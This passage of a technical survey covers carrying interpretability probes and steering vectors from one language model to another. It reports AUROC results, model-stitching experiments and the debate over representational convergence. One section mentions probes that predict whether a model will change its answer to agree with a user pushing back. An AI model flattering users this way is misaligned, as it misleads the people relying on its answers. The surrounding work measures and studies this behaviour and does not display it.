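| XSTest (safe and unsafe requests) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 4 or fewer |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 21 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 57 |

The transferred probes lose little performance, but the last column shows that a few dozen labels would be enough to train an equally good probe on the new model. The table understates the loss on TruthfulQA, where a probe that also accounted for the spread within each class scored 0.93 on its own model but only 0.81 after transfer. Choosing the probe that works best on the old model can therefore be a mistake. Averaging transferred probes from several model families closed about two fifths of the remaining gap on the last three datasets.

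Sadeghi and Becker got similar results for truth and sentiment using a different kind of map between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65–79%, still more than the steering vectors in nine of the 12 cases.

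A developer can also transfer a probe without fitting a map between the models. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of 300 or more fixed "anchor" texts. Both models process the same anchors, so their lists of angles have the same length and order. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these angles. Probes trained on one model's angles and applied to other models predicted the correct answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with an average AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.962 for each model's own probe. Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches on their own four tasks, and the fitted rotation scored 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC higher than the anchors, depending on the probe.

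### When the signal is there but the old probe misses it

A probe carried over from another model can do much worse than one trained on the target model. Bakker and Louizos used probes to predict, early in a solution, whether a model would solve a maths problem. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785, while one carried over from another model scored 0.524, close to chance. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in the test, so its design may be the cause, but its training also differed from that of the other models. Probes for trivia questions did carry over to GPT-OSS.

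On two-choice TruthfulQA questions, every "truth" probe transferred to Llama 3.2 3B from another model scored near chance, while the probe made for Llama itself did well. Across models and question sets, transferred truth probes worked better in models that answered more questions correctly. Probes that predicted which option a model was about to choose, right or wrong, transferred almost perfectly. One possible explanation is that the transferred truth probes partly detect the model's choice, which is a reliable sign of the truth only in a model that is usually right.

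When labels depend on the model's behaviour, a carried probe can also be wrong about the new model because it predicts what the old one would have done. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The models' own probes scored 0.78, and the carried ones scored 0.71. On prompts where the user pushed for a different answer, the models often differed in whether they changed their answers (a kappa of 0.26), and this accounted for nearly all of the drop.

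Carmichael's error signal has the same difficulty, because each model makes its own mistakes. At least in GPT-2, the signal also lies mostly in directions with little variance, which Alpman and Altun found match less well between models. Nobody appears to have tried using a probe for it on another model. Results on maths problems suggest this might work. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the model, yet transferred probes for correctness averaged 0.752 within the main group of models, against 0.818 for the models' own probes. Carmichael's signal may transfer less well, though, because models may agree more about which maths problems are hard.

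### Stitching models together

A stricter test is to start processing a text in one model and finish in another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of different-sized models from the same family. They trained two maps together, one in each direction, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't reproduce the original. Then they put the small model's mapped activations into the large model and measured the large model's next-token loss.

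| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model's activations in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The Pythia and Gemma combinations predicted worse than their small models alone, and their perplexity was more than twice that of their large models. Only the GPT-2 combination matched its small model. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the combinations' losses as close to those of the original models.

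Across eight classification datasets, probes transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M were on average about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes built on a few autoencoder features transferred worse when the task involved programming code or identifying languages.

For steering, they used vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language. The table shows how often the 9B model answered in the intended language.

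| Language | Its own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |

The French result suggests that the 9B model's own vector was poor, so a carried vector can look good just because the comparison is weak. Carried vectors worked more than half the time for six of the 20 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The same six did best when the researchers carried vectors from the 9B model to the 2B. Transfer tended to work better for languages more common in OpenWebText, the text they used to fit the maps, as one would expect if a map learns only the directions the model uses on that text.

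Other researchers have used fitted maps to transfer steering vectors between models. Bello, Das and colleagues transferred them from small to large models in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025). *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a rotation fitted on news sentences transferred facts, such as a country's capital, between models trained separately on different languages.

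### Why a close fit isn't enough

Alpman and Altun compared their rotation with more flexible maps, including ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and small neural networks. The flexible maps predicted held-out activations better, with an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the rotation. But probes transferred with them performed worse, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88. Fitting the maps on 20,000 sentences instead of 600 didn't change which did better.

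Flexible maps such as ridge regression can lose part of a probe's signal because they shrink low-variance directions. The top quarter of directions held about 97% of the variance in the sentences used to fit the maps, so the other directions hardly affected the fit. Ridge regression shrank the lowest-variance quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter. But about 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and 40% of the MATH-500 probe's lay outside the top quarter. A rotation can't shrink anything it maps, so it keeps more of the signal these probes use.

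Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found a larger gap between how closely mapped activations matched the real ones and how useful they were. The researchers mapped activations from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M, two thirds of the way through each model, and inserted them into the larger model while it answered questions that required combining several facts. After all activations were rescaled to the same length, the mapped ones had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the real ones.

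| What the larger model received | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| A text message from the smaller model, replacing the source text | 8.3% |
| Mapped activations, added weakly | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations in place of its own, at the right length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from the wrong question | 0.5% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |

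The slight gain from adding the activations could easily have been due to chance. But this part of the experiment could hardly have succeeded, because the larger model could answer few of the questions and the smaller one, having read the same prompt, probably knew nothing the larger one didn't. Replacing the activations is a more informative test, because it ruined the performance of a model that had been answering some questions correctly. Zhang and Xin take the wrong-question control as a sign that the mapped activations carried something specific to each question. But the two conditions got 0.8% and 0.5% of the questions right, only two or three per run, and that difference is too small to show this.

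A map can also reach a cosine of 0.97 without conveying any information about the text. If 94% of every activation's squared length comes from a component that is the same for all texts, a map that always outputs that component will have a cosine of √0.94 ≈ 0.97. The map here did convey some information, since it explained 88% of the variance, but the remaining 12% could still include what the model needs to answer. This is consistent with the probe results, because a probe needs only one number from each activation, while replacement needs every number that later layers use.

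### Are models converging on the same representation?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a reason to expect transfer. It holds that as neural networks grow more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across text and images. The main evidence was that, as models improved, the captions a language model represented as similar increasingly belonged to images that a vision model represented as similar. If the hypothesis is right, maps between models should get better with scale.

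Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with model size even when nothing is shared. CKA, the measure of similar arrangement used to compare seeds, is one of them. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d entries each, measured on n texts, it comes out near

(d/n) / (1 + d/n)

which is 0.5 for 1,000 entries and 1,000 texts, but only 0.09 with 10,000 texts. Deeper models get a further boost if researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which text in one model went with which in the other, and compared the real score with the shuffled ones. CKA's upward trend largely disappeared. Agreement on nearest neighbours remained, though agreement on the distances to them did not. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis,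 in which models converge only on which items are close together.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) extends the distinction between relations and exact distances to larger-scale structure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can hide real convergence. Among the original LLaMA models, correcting the best score over all layers turned a rising trend into a falling one, but comparing fixed layers did not. They consider overall convergence an open question.

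This dispute matters less for probes than it seems, because two models could arrange their representations identically and still have coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that languages share abstract structure but differ in their surface rules. They trained small transformers on artificial languages built that way. Models trained separately on two languages arranged translated sentences similarly in their middle layers. Within a single model, the languages came to share coordinates only when the training text mixed them often enough. Separately trained models have nothing comparable to align their coordinates, so a probe still needs a map from one model's coordinates to the other's.

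### Does the architecture force shared directions?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear signals follow from the transformer's design. Attention heads and the final scoring matrix read the residual stream through linear maps. Suppose one of these maps reads a feature such as "France" as w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector. Two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to w give the same reading, so everything this map can read about the feature lies along w, whatever the input sentence.

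The proof assumes an additive residual stream, linear reading steps and a feature that some fixed weighted sum can recover in every relevant context. The last assumption is close to what a probe is meant to test. The subspace is also shared only between contexts within one model. In the toy example, models 1 and 2 both satisfy the theorem but use different directions.

In Llama 3 8B, the activation for a class name such as "France" was usually closer to indirect descriptions of the same class than to those of other classes. This held in 86–98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. Saurez and colleagues tested four model families in all, but finding such a direction in each family is evidence only that a new probe can be made for each one, not that a probe made for one model works on another.

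### What a similarity score can justify

A high score on neighbour lists or CKA, once corrected for chance, is a good reason to try fitting a map. A high cosine after fitting shows that the map reproduces the strongest directions. Neither result shows that the map carries a particular signal, and a low cosine doesn't show that it fails to. On MATH-500, the transferred probes kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC, although their directions had a cosine of only about 0.13 with those of the new model's own probes.

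Only labelled examples from the new model can show whether an old probe works on it. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. On each of Alpman and Altun's four tasks, a new probe needed fewer than 100 labels to match a single probe carried over from another model, so a developer with enough labels to check an old probe often has enough to train a new one.
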